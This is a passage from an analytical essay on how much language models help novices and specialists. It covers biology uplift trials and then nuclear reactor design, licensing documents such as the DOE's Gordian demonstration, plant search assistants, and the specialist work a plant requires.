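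The main measures also differed, as Zhang and colleagues averaged scores over separate tasks, while Hong and colleagues counted only people who had succeeded at three tasks. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, explains how hard it is to complete a series of steps. If a project has seven steps, each with a 50% chance of working, the whole project has less than a 1% chance of working. A model that made one step certain to work would only double that chance.

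The calculation assumes that success at each step is independent of success at the others, but the Active Site results suggest otherwise. In the internet-only group, 18% assembled the DNA and 12% produced the virus. If those successes were unrelated, only about 2% would have managed both, but 6.6% completed all three core tasks. A few capable or persistent people did well at everything. Olvera's example therefore understates their chance of completing a chain of steps and overstates everyone else's.

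The most obvious explanation is that laboratory work takes manual skill, which is hard to learn from text. This fits with both groups rating YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, presumably because it's easier to copy a technique after seeing someone do it. But more than half of the people with only the internet learned to grow cells, which specialists had expected to be difficult without a teacher.

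Jia, Bostock and Mak of SecureBio think people overstate this barrier. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, they warn biosecurity professionals not to rely on inexperience to prevent misuse, since the simplest routes to it need only basic laboratory skills.

A later analysis of the trial by SecureBio and RAND also suggests that missing manual skill was only part of the problem. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans looked at the DNA task, in which people first had to choose the right pieces from a set of 17, a step they could do entirely on a computer. Of the 60 people with models who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having asked for the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 succeeded, which made it look as if the rest had failed at the laboratory bench.

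But many of the 56 had also asked for several extra pieces. Rodriguez and colleagues read the laboratory notebooks and found that 27 of the 60 had used a wrong combination in their last attempt and another four had used the wrong method. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, so the success rate at the bench was 12 in 29 (41%), about twice the rate of 12 in 56 (21%) based on the original count.

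The conversations show that the models often gave wrong advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior researchers, told Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". We can't tell how many of the 31 people with an unworkable plan would have succeeded with a good one, since some would probably have failed at the lab work anyway. But the laboratory trial partly tested planning, and many participants failed that part.

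The last explanation is that people used the models badly. In the laboratory, 40% of those with models never uploaded a picture, although they could have photographed their cells and asked what was wrong. Heavier users did no better at growing cells, so using a chatbot more may not help. Over the weeks, people with models came to think the models were helping less, while people without them increasingly believed a model would have helped.

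Hong and colleagues acknowledge that more skilled users might have gained more. The screen study supports this, because its novices also did worse with the models than the models did alone. Novices used the models poorly in both studies, so poor use alone doesn't explain why the results differ. But it may have done more harm in the laboratory, where one bad piece of advice could waste days of work.

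### What newer models might change

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of either study with 2026 models. It is hard to run trials quickly enough to keep up with new releases. One of the Active Site trial's organisers writes, in reflections published by METR, that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Setting it up had taken a team of four more than a year. The organiser recommends a new trial about every six months, with benchmarks used in between.

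The indirect evidence suggests newer models would help more. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled people in the DNA task, and that they handle badly written questions better. Hindustan Times reports that recent models alone score between 55% and 61% on the virology troubleshooting test, about as well as teams of top virologists. In the screen study, novices working with older models scored 28%.

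The gain on questions answered on a screen has therefore probably grown. A novice who copied out a recent model's answers to the troubleshooting test would score about twice as high as the novices in the study. It is harder to guess how much the laboratory results would improve, because people with correct advice still have to carry out the work, and most of those who had a workable plan in the DNA task failed.

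After seeing the results, the forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey predicted that 7% of people with language models would complete the core tasks if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They had been too optimistic the first time and may now have overcorrected. Most answered before anyone had shown how many failures came from bad advice, which is easier for developers to fix than a lack of manual skill.

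### Whether specialists gain more

Critics of the Active Site trial argue that novices are the wrong people to study. Specialists know what to ask and can spot a bad answer, so they will benefit from a better model long before novices do. By the time a trial finds that novices can complete a dangerous project, specialists may have been using the same model abilities for months or years. The people behind past biological attacks were also often trained scientists.

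Some evidence suggests that specialists gain more than novices. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, the biologists' accuracy rose more than three times as much as the students', though both gains could have been due to chance. In a 2026 trial by Anthropic, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with language models and 0.37 with only the internet. The graders judged that even the best plans weren't fully workable.

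The main reply is that there are far more novices than specialists. Suppose a country has 200,000 specialists and 300 million other people, and one person in a million in each group wants to do serious harm. That makes 300 dangerous novices and, on average, 0.2 dangerous specialists. Even if each specialist were 100 times as likely to succeed, novices would still account for 15 times as many expected successes. But if a model helps only specialists, the number of novices doesn't affect what the model adds.

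Specialists also may not always benefit first. Their ability to reject a model's bad answers is valuable while the model is often wrong, but once it is right more often than they are, overruling it starts to do harm, as it seems to have done for the novices in the screen study. Specialists also have less to gain on questions they can already answer. Their advantage probably lasts longest in work where they have to decide which question to ask.

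A trial could settle some of this, but specialists are difficult to test. METR notes that they are harder to recruit, and that success is harder to define for new research than for an established procedure. Specialists also differ from one another much more than novices do. Researchers could account for these differences by having each specialist do two similar tasks, one with a model and one without, and comparing each person's two results.

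The number of novices who try matters much less for a power plant than for an attack, where one success in a million attempts matters a great deal. A million novices drafting reactor plans wouldn't produce a plant, because none of them would have a site or a licence. If language models lead to more or cheaper reactors, it will almost certainly be by helping specialists. What novices gain is still worth knowing for other purposes, such as judging whether a town councillor can use a chatbot to prepare sensible questions about a proposed plant.

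### What carries over to planning a plant

Writing a plan for a plant looks most like the screen tasks, because people find technical information, combine it and write an answer without handling equipment. We can reasonably infer from Zhang and colleagues' results that novices with a chatbot would write better concept descriptions than novices with only a search engine. Recent models would probably widen the gap.

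Neither 4.16 nor 1.4 is a usable estimate of how much a chatbot would help a novice plan a reactor, so the size of the gain is a guess. It could be smaller than in biology because NuScale's published application is already available as a good example. In the virology design task, models made no clear difference once everyone had the key paper. A novice who starts from NuScale's application is in a similar position, although the application is far longer than a research paper. Someone who doesn't know it exists would probably gain much more from asking a chatbot.

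Unlike a plant design, the biology questions also had answer keys. In EngDesign, a test of open design problems, models did much worse than they do on problems with a set answer. Nobody has measured what a novice adds to a model on that kind of task, so the person's choices about cost, size or location might improve the plan. On technical matters, it is safer to assume that the plan will be no better than the model's own work, and perhaps worse.

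Novices planning a nuclear plant would probably be overconfident too, since people were overconfident both with and without models. People who are wrong more than half the time when they feel certain about a virology answer are unlikely to judge their answers about cooling pumps much better. Most participants in the screen study tried to check the models' answers, so telling novices to check their work wouldn't be enough to fix this.

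Construction looks more like the laboratory work, and the DNA task is the most useful comparison. Many people started that task with a plan that couldn't work. They had unusually good feedback, since they could send in DNA samples every day, get the sequence back within 24 hours and start again as often as they liked. Many were still using the wrong pieces in their last attempt. A company building a reactor gets much slower feedback. It might find out that a cooling system is too small when a regulator reviews the calculation or, if nobody catches the error, when the plant needs the system in an accident.

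Otherwise, the trial is a poor guide to a reactor project. Active Site supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, and Hong and colleagues caution against concluding that their participants could have set up a laboratory themselves. A reactor project has to obtain the equivalent of all these things before construction can start. It also needs hundreds of people to work from the same documents, while everyone in the trial worked alone. Neither study offers evidence on whether a chatbot would help or hinder such an organisation.

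A nuclear trial would be easier to run than the biology trials in some respects, because it would need no laboratory and planning a civilian plant is legal and fairly harmless. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, and METR says finding capable staff was a bigger obstacle than money. Researchers could, for instance, ask novices to adapt a published reactor design to a higher power, and give one group a search engine, another a chatbot and a third an agent that can run simulations. They would also need to let the agent do the task alone.

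The Active Site results suggest scoring such a trial on a series of intermediate steps, since no novice would produce a licensable design. Reactor engineers could check, for example, whether the novice noticed that the emergency cooling had to change, resized it correctly and included a pump failure in the accident calculations. The engineers shouldn't know who had a model, but they might guess from the writing, because participants with models in the screen study wrote longer and slightly less clear answers.

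## What happens when nuclear specialists use language models

Nobody appears to have run a controlled trial with nuclear specialists either. The evidence comes from a workshop, a government demonstration, a laboratory study and announcements by companies that sell or use the tools. Most of these sources come from organizations that have a reason to want the tools to work. The sources show which parts of the job specialists handed over and where they had to step in, but give no reliable figure for how much faster or better the specialists worked.

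### One day at Oak Ridge

On 1 May 2025, Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee gave 14 teams of researchers one day to try general chatbots on problems from their own fields. *Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models* (Almeldein, Alnaggar and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. Six teams worked on fusion and eight on fission. They used the versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and a few other models available that spring, including GPT-4.5.

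A team of four fusion researchers wanted a plan for an AI model that could simulate a reactor and help control it. They gave GPT-4.5 their notes and a list of their specialties, and it divided the project into tasks. Each researcher then worked on one part for two to three hours. By the end of the day, they had a concept paper with objectives, tasks and measures of success, but no details of how to build the model.

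The fission teams had similar experiences. These are five of the eight:

| Task | What the team got | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Planning experiments for advanced reactors | A complete programme with a budget, and a list of gaps in what is known about corrosion | No technical detail on how to carry it out |
| Reviewing corrosion by molten salt | A review of simulation studies | Missed leading studies behind paywalls |
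| Predicting damage to materials | A model that fitted the data well, with code for the program Mathematica | Problems with Python code; the model still needed extensive checking |
| Ranking medical isotopes | A correct account of what Oak Ridge's own research reactor can produce | General answers that missed the latest research |
| Raising the power of a pressurised water reactor | An outline of how to link the neutron, coolant, fuel and structural calculations | No working input files |

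The last team's task is the closest to designing a plant. The chatbot identified suitable programs and explained how to connect them, which is roughly what a good textbook chapter would provide. But some of the programs were export-controlled, and the chatbot couldn't write files that would run on them. Other teams that used restricted programs such as MCNP had the same problem, even after a lot of prompting.

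No team got production-ready code, meaning code reliable enough for regular use, during the one-day workshop, but few people could write such code in a day without a chatbot. The successes are also hard to judge, because the teams assessed their own work and nobody did the same tasks without a model for comparison. The assessment also depends on what the assessor knows. The corrosion review, for example, would have looked complete to anyone who didn't already know about the missing studies.

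These models are now about 17 months old, and writing input files has improved more than anything else on the list. Texas A&M Engineering describes tools by a doctoral student, Zavier Ndum Ndum, including AutoSAM, that connect a language model to simulation programs, write the input files and try to fix errors when a run stops. The PHITSBench results suggest that the Oak Ridge chatbots mainly lacked documentation. If a team with legal access to the programs repeated the power increase today, it would probably get files that run, though somebody would still have to check them.

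### A safety analysis in a new format

The Department of Energy (2026) announced in March that an AI tool had produced a 208-page licensing document in one day, a job that typically takes a team of people four to six weeks. The tool was Everstar's Gordian. Microsoft and the Idaho and Argonne national laboratories also took part. FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* also lists the NRC as a collaborator, but the department's announcement doesn't.

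The department authorises some demonstration reactors under its own rules, but commercial reactors need a licence from the NRC. A developer that has been through the department's process therefore has to present much of the same information again in a different form. Gordian did this for a generic high-temperature gas-cooled reactor that the department's National Reactor Innovation Center uses as an example.

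Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) describes what Gordian was given to work with. Its main source was a preliminary safety analysis of the reactor. It also had safety analyses of the Idaho site and of a test facility for very small reactors. Specialists had written all three documents. Gordian could also search the NRC's public library and federal regulations. Experts then wrote "skill modules", sets of instructions for each step. These specified which NRC requirements applied, what each section had to contain and how Gordian should check its own work. They also limited Gordian to writing only what it could cite.

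The output was only chapter 5 of an application, though FedScoop calls it a "208-page license application".

Converting a safety analysis takes much less work than creating one. To create one, specialists have to work out which accidents could happen, calculate what the reactor would do in each, and change the design if the result is unacceptable. The preliminary analysis already contained work of this kind. Gordian could take a figure from it, such as the highest fuel temperature after a loss of cooling, and put it in the right section with a citation. If the figure was missing, Gordian could flag the gap, but somebody would have to do the calculation.

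Listing the gaps may have been the most useful thing the tool did, because a licensing team could use the list to see which analyses to commission next. The department's spokesperson told Nuclear News that the draft was incomplete because the source documents were incomplete, and called this "a direct reflection of the inputs, not a failure of the tool". That seems fair, but it also means the draft's quality depended heavily on work specialists had done beforehand.

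Gordian also had trouble distinguishing safety limits from operating ranges. Suppose a reactor's coolant normally runs at 700 to 750 °C and must never exceed 900 °C (invented figures). If the draft gives 900 °C as the top of the operating range, it allows the plant to run with no safety margin. The number would still match the source, so a reviewer who only checked that each citation was real would miss the mistake. The department's announcement doesn't mention this problem.

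### Who checked it, and how much time it saved

The department says an expert evaluated the draft for accuracy, missing information, consistency, grammar and structure. According to Nuclear News, the reviewer found it "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document", meaning a first issue that people expect to revise. Neither account describes the reviewer as independent of the project or mentions a review by the NRC. The department plans to have a "reviewing agent", presumably another AI tool, compare future drafts with NRC guidance. That could catch missing sections, but two language models may well misread the same sentence in the same way.

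The one day is the time Gordian took to generate the document. It doesn't appear to include the time experts spent writing the skill modules or checking the result. The four to six weeks is what such work typically takes, since no team of people did the same conversion alongside the tool. The saving is really:

time saved = time for a team to write it − (preparation + generation + checking and correction)

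If experts needed two weeks to check and correct the draft, a company would save a little under three weeks on a five-week job, before subtracting any preparation time. That would still be worthwhile, and the company could reuse the skill modules for its next application.

The conversion is also a small part of the work on a new reactor. Suppose an application had 20 chapters, and each took ten people six weeks to write. At 40 hours a week, that comes to 48,000 hours. NuScale spent more than 2 million hours developing the information for its application, so a tool that wrote all 20 chapters instantly would have saved about 2.4% of that time. The share would be larger for a developer that had finished its analyses and only needed to reformat them, which is the case the department tested.

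The announcement also cites a recent study to say that AI could cut both drafting and review times by as much as 50%. The claim closely matches one in the abstract of *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, an Idaho National Laboratory white paper by Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues (2026). That paper proposes a way to test a different tool, from Microsoft, and has no results yet, so the 50% figure is a hope. It looks especially optimistic for review, because the NRC spent over 250,000 staff hours reviewing NuScale's application, and a faster draft doesn't by itself give reviewers less to check.

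The proposed test is much better than the one in the announcement. Microsoft's tool would write a safety analysis for a facility that already has an approved one, using the same data. Safety analysts who had no part in the approved version would use a checklist to compare the two. The team would also generate sections more than once to see whether the content stayed the same, and ask the tool questions that the source documents can't answer. Department staff would review a version as if it had been submitted for approval. A pass would be good evidence that the tool can reproduce a finished analysis. It would be weaker evidence of how the tool would do on a new reactor, since the team would choose the source documents with help from the people who wrote the approved version.

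### Assistants at operating plants

Most nuclear specialists who use language models at work probably use them to find information. Atomic Canyon, a Californian company, began in 2023 by downloading about 53 million pages of public NRC documents, according to The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used* (2025). It then used a supercomputer to train search models for nuclear text, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Frontier supercomputer ushers in new era of nuclear AI*. Such models turn each passage into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for passages that have similar meanings. An engineer can then find a relevant passage even if it shares few words with the question.

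Atomic Canyon's first big customer was Diablo Canyon, California's only operating nuclear plant, where staff began using the company's tool, Neutron, regularly in August 2025. A year later, after a six-month pilot, the company launched the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, or NIVA, for all of North America's nuclear plants (Atomic Canyon, 2026). EPRI, the Nuclear Energy Institute and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that promotes safe operation, helped develop it. The three organizations had picked the company through a competition, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026).

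NIVA has two functions. The first answers questions using technical and regulatory documents, which it cites. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* lists NRC guides, industry standards and EPRI's technical reports among NIVA's sources. The second searches operating experience, the industry's records of problems at plants and how staff dealt with them. An engineer with a vibrating pump could find out whether another plant has had the same trouble. A third, for troubleshooting, is in development.

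US nuclear plants have adopted AI tools quickly. IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, reported in October 2026 that AI companies had offered their tools for nearly all of the 94 US reactors and that operators had accepted them for most (quoted at length in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI*, 2026). Another supplier, Nuclearn, claims more than 65 US partners. Plants must document every potential problem, from a cracked sidewalk to a fault in the reactor, and Nuclearn's tools help staff search those records and file the paperwork faster.

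Using a language model to search defect reports is fairly safe, because an engineer reads the results. Using one to sort reports by urgency is riskier. If the model marks a serious report as low priority, nobody may read it for weeks, and until then the engineers would have no chance to notice the error. A plant could measure how often this happens by having staff re-sort a random sample of the low-priority reports without seeing the model's choices.

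The published figures for time saved are more like promises than measurements. Before Diablo Canyon's staff had used Neutron, the American Nuclear Society's *PG&E launches AI solution at Diablo Canyon* reported that the tool would cut search times "from hours to seconds". In August 2026 NuScale said Nuclearn's tools would cut its search times by up to 80% (Nuclear Engineering International, 2026). Atomic Canyon says NIVA's users have started to see benefits but gives no figure. No independent body seems to have measured any of these savings.

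Even an accurate figure for search time would overstate the effect on the whole job. If an engineer spends a fifth of the week looking for documents and a tool cuts that time by 80%, the engineer saves 16% of the week. That is a large benefit from a piece of software, but it won't make a plant's paperwork five times faster. Some of the saved time will also go on checking answers.

Neither NIVA nor Nuclearn's models have any role in running the reactors, according to the IEEE Spectrum report. At Diablo Canyon, the plant's independent safety committee has looked at how staff use Neutron. KCBX's *PG&E reports on Diablo Canyon’s future to an independent safety committee* (2026) quotes the committee's consultant, Richard McWhorter, as saying that people still make the decisions and validate what the tool finds. He had no significant safety concerns but advised the committee to review the plans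 frequently. His account came from a demonstration by the plant's owner, so it is better evidence of what the rules are than of how carefully staff follow them.

### Drafting a request to raise a plant's power

Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory tried using a language model for licence amendment requests, a task between searching for documents and writing a new safety case. A plant's owner must ask the NRC to amend the plant's licence before making a change that goes beyond certain criteria, as raising the reactor's power usually does. The NRC has approved 172 power increases since the 1970s, adding about as much capacity as eight large reactors, so a model has plenty of earlier requests to learn from.

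*The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Interpret Technical Specifications* (Mapes, Al Rashdan and colleagues, 2025) first tested whether models could answer questions about these requests. The strongest models answered up to 100% of questions correctly, but a slightly different prompt could produce wrong answers, and each question typically took eight minutes. Weaker models answered 450 questions about one request, and none scored above 60%. Software wrote those questions and graded the answers, so some scores may be wrong.

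The sensitivity to wording is more worrying than the 60%. An engineer who asks a question once can't tell that a small change in wording would have produced a different answer. Asking again in different words is an easy check, but it only catches errors that vary with the wording, and at eight minutes a question it isn't especially quick.

The team then had models recreate an actual request from the Farley plant in Alabama. The drafts improved most when the team organised text from earlier requests in a database and gave the model relevant examples with its instructions. Fine-tuning also helped. The team's statistical tests showed no improvement from retrieval, which is surprising because Gordian relies on it.

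The two findings may not conflict. For the full Farley request, Mapes and colleagues measured the drafts by how similar they were to the real document:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The lists of numbers a and b represent the two texts, and a result of 1 means that the lists point in the same direction. Retrieval can make a draft easier to check by giving a source for each statement, without making the draft more like the original. The measure is also a poor guide to safety. A draft that copied the request word for word except for a wrong reactor power would score close to 1, but the NRC would have to reject it.

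Models also went wrong in four ways when they answered questions using retrieved documents. Sometimes they were given the wrong document, relied on source text that contained errors, ignored the document and answered from memory, or made things up. In each case the user sees a confident answer, and only somebody who opens the right document can tell what happened. The researchers plan to work on all four problems and to record how people draft these requests, so that a model can follow the same steps.

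Together, the study and the Oak Ridge workshop suggest that a model can write much of a request to raise a plant's power output before anyone has shown that the plant can run at the higher level. The Farley text existed only because engineers had already done the analysis.

### Whether writing the safety case is part of the check

Some critics think that tools like Gordian automate the wrong thing. The most detailed version of this argument is *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025), published in November 2025 by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation often critical of the AI industry. The paper argues that the purpose of licensing is to reason about a plant's safety, explore trade-offs between designs and communicate why the plant is safe, and that the documents come out of that process. If a model writes the documents directly, a company can end up with the text without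 having done the thinking. The paper also warns that a tiny mistake in licensing can cascade into a catastrophe.

Suppose an engineer has to explain why a reactor can still cool its core if a pump fails. She starts to write that a second pump takes over, looks up its power supply, and finds that both pumps depend on the same cable. Writing the explanation led her to the fault. If a model had written "a second, redundant pump provides cooling", she might have accepted the sentence without checking the power supply.

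But Guerra and Khlaaf go too far in claiming that AI can't support the aims of licensing at all. A model that lists missing information, as Gordian did, can alert engineers to questions they overlooked. Much of an application also requires little new reasoning. When specialists have already analysed a reactor for one agency, reformatting their results by hand for another probably teaches them something, but much less than the original analysis did. Guerra and Khlaaf's argument is stronger for accident analyses of a new design than for the kind of conversion that the department demonstrated.

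The department replies that specialists stay in charge, describing the process as "experts design, AI accelerates, and experts validate". Its spokesperson told Nuclear News that it wants AI to write the drafts so that experts can spend their time refining and reviewing them. The developers of other tools say much the same. Yang Liu, who supervises the Texas A&M work, wants a person to verify what the model retrieves, and Nicholas Buggs, an NRC technology official, told a symposium that the agency's experts are "always validating" what its AI tools produce.

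This reply assumes that experts are as good at finding mistakes in a model's draft as they were at avoiding them in their own. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, can lead people to accept wrong answers or stop looking for problems the machine hasn't flagged. A fluent draft with citations is likely to encourage it. It can affect specialists too, particularly after they have read 200 pages without finding anything wrong.

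The number of errors left in a document depends on both the writing and the checking:

errors left = errors in the draft × (1 − share that reviewers catch)

Suppose a team's draft has 10 errors and a separate reviewer catches 80% of them, leaving 2. A model's draft also has 10 errors, but the reviewer trusts it more and catches only half, leaving 5. The model would have to make no more than 4 errors for the final document to be as good. It might manage that on a routine section, and a tool that flags inconsistencies could also help the reviewer catch more. Nobody seems to have measured error counts or catch rates for nuclear documents. A fairly easy test would be to put known errors into drafts, label some as a model's work and some as a colleague's, and count how many the specialists find.

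How long people will keep their present role is also uncertain. In a December 2025 talk at the International Atomic Energy Agency, Rian Bahran, the department's deputy assistant secretary for nuclear reactors, promised humans "in the loop" for AI-driven design. But one of his slides also predicted less than 5% human intervention in the normal operation of future plants, as 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms* reports. Khlaaf saw this as a move away from human control. Guerra, who was in the audience, worried that people would lose the know-how to step in when something went wrong.

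The slide was about running plants, so it doesn't prove that the department plans to drop expert review of licensing documents. Routine operation with little intervention can also be safe if automatic systems are reliable and staff practise for emergencies. But Guerra's worry applies to licensing too. Today's reviewers can spot a mistake in an accident analysis because many of them have spent years writing such analyses. If models write the drafts, the next generation of reviewers will have less of that practice, and the effect may not show up in tests of the drafts' quality.

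The safest arrangement is probably for specialists to do and explain the accident analysis before using a model to look for gaps, inconsistencies and missing references. This saves less time than having the model write the draft. For routine conversions, the department's order of work seems reasonable, as long as someone outside the project checks the result.

### What the specialists supplied

In all these cases, specialists did the parts an ordinary user would find hardest. At Oak Ridge, they chose problems worth solving and recognised when a parameter was wrong. For the Everstar demonstration, they wrote the safety analyses, the instructions and the review. At Idaho, experts verified the answers used to test the strongest models. Almeldein and colleagues attribute the workshop's successes to prompts written by experts, though newer models probably need less careful prompting.

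A novice could copy much of the Everstar demonstration. It used open-source documents, so anyone could in principle give the same ones to a strong general chatbot and ask for chapter 5. The skill modules would be harder to replace, but a chatbot could write its own version from the NRC's public guidance. The result might look a lot like Gordian's first draft, but it would describe the laboratory's generic reactor, and the novice would have to notice any confusion between a safety limit and an operating range.

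There is a little evidence about people between specialists and ordinary users. Liu says that undergraduates at Texas A&M learned simulation programs faster with Ndum's tools. He gives no figures, and these students had teachers who could tell them when a result made no sense. Still, his account suggests that a motivated beginner could use the tools to learn, which may be more useful than any plan they produce on the first day.

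The specialist and the novice would probably differ most in what they could do with the list of missing information. If the tool reports that the documents contain no analysis of a pump failure, a specialist knows which program to run, what data it needs and roughly what the answer should be. A novice can ask an agent to run a simulation, but would need a specialist to judge whether the result belongs in a safety analysis.

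## Which experts are needed to turn a draft into a plant

Deciding whether a simulation belongs in a safety analysis is one of many jobs that require a specialist. Some of these jobs, such as drilling into the ground at the site, come before the safety analysis, and many more come after. The table lists nine stages that a draft goes through. In real projects the stages overlap, and people may have to return to an early stage because of a problem at a late one.

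| Stage | Specialists | What they check or redo | What a language model can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site study | Geologists; seismic engineers; flood, weather and environmental specialists | Drill and sample the ground; estimate earthquakes and floods; measure local weather | Summarise existing surveys |
| Design | Reactor physicists; heat-removal, materials, structural, and instrumentation and control engineers; human-factors specialists | Recalculate the core, cooling and structures together; choose metals; test whether operators can use the controls | Write and run simulations; compare options; draft specifications |
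| Safety analysis | Accident analysts; probabilistic risk specialists; radiation protection specialists | Decide which accidents to analyse; estimate how likely they are and the doses they cause | Write input files; look for gaps |
| Licensing | Licensing engineers; lawyers; security and emergency planners | Match evidence to each requirement; write site plans; answer the regulator's questions | Draft much of the text; track questions |
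| Procurement | Finance specialists; buyers; quality assurance auditors | Raise the money; audit suppliers; compare parts with specifications | Compare bids; find missing certificates |
| Construction | Construction managers; engineers; welders; inspectors | Build to the drawings; test welds; record and correct departures | Draft schedules and change requests; search records |
| Fuel supply | Fuel engineers; reactor physicists; specialists in transport and nuclear material accounting | Check the fuel's enrichment and dimensions; account for all of it | Draft orders and stock reports |
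| Commissioning | Test engineers; control engineers; reactor physicists; operators | Test pumps, valves and alarms; compare the real core with the calculations | Draft test procedures; flag odd readings |
| Operation | Licensed operators; maintenance, radiation protection and security staff | Run, refuel and repair the plant; respond to faults | Search records of past problems; draft reports |

### What specialists do with the draft

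Suppose a novice has asked a chatbot to draft plans for a small pressurised water reactor, based on a published design but with more power, and a utility takes the draft seriously. Nobody has chosen a site yet, so the draft has to assume some level of earthquake shaking. Drilling at the real site may reveal soft soil that makes the shaking stronger. Structural engineers would then thicken walls and add supports to pipes. But a pipe with more supports has less room to expand when it gets hot, so the engineers would also have to recalculate the stress in it.

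The extra power creates work for almost everyone. More power usually means more neutrons, which make a steel reactor vessel more brittle over the decades, so materials engineers have to check that the vessel will still be tough enough at the end of its life. Instrumentation and control engineers look for faults that could disable several safety channels together, such as a software error they all share. If the draft relies on an operator opening a valve within ten minutes of an alarm, human-factors specialists can test that step with real crews in a simulator. They may find that crews need fifteen minutes and, at the higher power, have only eight.

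Probabilistic risk specialists check claims that look like simple arithmetic. If a plant has two cooling pumps, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed, a chatbot might report a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing both. That is right only if the failures are independent. Suppose there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that a single fault, such as a damaged cable, disables both pumps:

chance of losing both ≈ 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.0011

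This is about 1 in 900, or 11 times the chatbot's figure. A current model would probably mention shared faults if someone asked, and it can certainly do the sum. Justifying the 1 in 1,000 is much harder. Analysts use failure records from other plants, trace the cables and pipes through the design, and later walk through the building to check whether it matches the design.

Radiation protection specialists redo the dose calculations with the site's own weather and check that maintenance staff can reach the equipment without too much exposure. Security specialists write a plan for the actual site, partly from non-public information. Quality assurance staff check that everyone used the same version of the design. If the structural engineers use last month's pump weights, their results may not apply to the current design, even if they make no mistakes in the calculation.

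During construction, welders first prove their skill on test pieces, and inspectors then examine the important welds with X-rays or ultrasound. Software can help read the scans, but people still have to make the welds and cut out bad ones. During commissioning, physicists compare the core with their predictions for the first time, at very low power. Even for these tests, only people with an NRC licence may work the reactor's controls in the US, so the utility has to train its operators years before it can sell any electricity.

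Two American projects show how much can go wrong after the design work. Both used the certified AP1000 reactor design and had NRC licences. The owners of the Summer project in South Carolina abandoned it in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. The Vogtle project in Georgia finished its two reactors in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original cost. Incomplete construction drawings were among the causes, so better drafting tools might have helped a little. Suppliers and crews also had to relearn work that the US industry had hardly done for decades.

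Even changes on paper took specialists' time at Vogtle. A company needs the NRC's approval to depart from the most protected part of a certified design. POWER reports that the NRC now thinks some of the Vogtle requests may not have been important to safety. A model could have drafted those requests in minutes, but the crews would still have had to wait for the NRC's decision.

### NuScale's first certification

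NuScale's first design certification application shows how much labour a reactor design takes before construction. World Nuclear News' *NuScale SMR receives US design certification approval* reports that NuScale says it spent over $500 million and 2 million hours on the work behind the 12,000-page application. In NuScale Power's *NuScale Submits First Ever SMR Design Certification Application*, an executive credits the work of more than 800 people over eight years.

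At 2,000 hours a year, 2 million hours is 1,000 years of work for one person, or eight years for about 125 people working full-time. Most of the 800 must therefore have worked on the application part-time or for only some of the eight years. The cost was about $250 an hour, although some of the money presumably paid for things other than labour. NuScale had an interest in showing how thorough it was, but its figure for hours would have to be about 125 times too high for one person to do the work in eight years.

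The review took more than three and a half years. The NRC's *Application Review Schedule for the NuScale US600 Design* shows that the agency received the application on 6 January 2017 and accepted it for review on 23 March. It issued its final safety evaluation on 28 August 2020, about 41 months after accepting the application and close to its 40-month target. Its staff spent 250,000 hours on the review, roughly one hour for every eight of NuScale's. AMS's *NuScale Completes NRC Phase One Review for SMR Design*, a company page and a fairly weak source, gives a figure of over 100,000 hours for the first phase alone, when staff wrote a preliminary evaluation and sent NuScale their questions.

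In a later report on lessons from the review, the NRC says that concentrating on a list of "highly challenging issues" that it kept with NuScale helped the two sides resolve them sooner. The NRC also thinks it should have streamlined its own evaluation report from the start and concentrated on what mattered most for safety. A language model might help shorten the report, but people who understood the reactor had to decide which issues belonged on the list.

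The certification became final in January 2023, but it didn't lead to a plant. Canary Media's *A small modular nuclear reactor just got US approval* noted that the cost targets had already gone up. In November 2023, NuScale and a group of utilities in Utah cancelled what would have been the first plant because too few buyers had signed up for its electricity. NuScale had meanwhile raised the output of each module from 50 to 77 megawatts, the same kind of change a novice requests by asking a chatbot for "the NuScale design, but more powerful." That change required a new application, which the NRC approved in 2025.

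### What a country needs besides a design

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a checklist for governments that are thinking about a first nuclear plant. IAEA's *Milestones in the Development of a National Infrastructure for Nuclear Power* covers 19 issues, and IAEA's *Nuclear Infrastructure Bibliography* collects guidance on each. They fall roughly into four groups:

- government and law: national position, legal framework, regulatory framework, safeguards (checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons), and stakeholder involvement
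- money, people and industry: funding and financing, management, human resource development, industrial involvement, and procurement
- safety and security: nuclear safety, radiation protection, emergency planning, nuclear security, and environmental protection
- physical systems: the electrical grid, the site and supporting facilities, the nuclear fuel cycle, and radioactive waste management

Reactor design isn't a separate item on the list because most countries new to nuclear power buy a design from an established company. They still have to do nearly everything on the list. IAEA's *Infrastructure development* estimates that preparation takes 10 to 15 years and that the commitment lasts around 100 years, including running the plant and dealing with its waste.

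A chatbot could draft a nuclear law in an afternoon, probably quite a good one, since many countries publish theirs. A parliament would still have to pass it, and the country would need inspectors who could enforce it. The grid may also limit the reactor's size. If one large reactor supplies a third of a small country's electricity and shuts down suddenly, the rest of the grid may fail too, cutting off the outside power the plant relies on to run its cooling systems. The government might have to choose a smaller reactor or spend years building new power lines.

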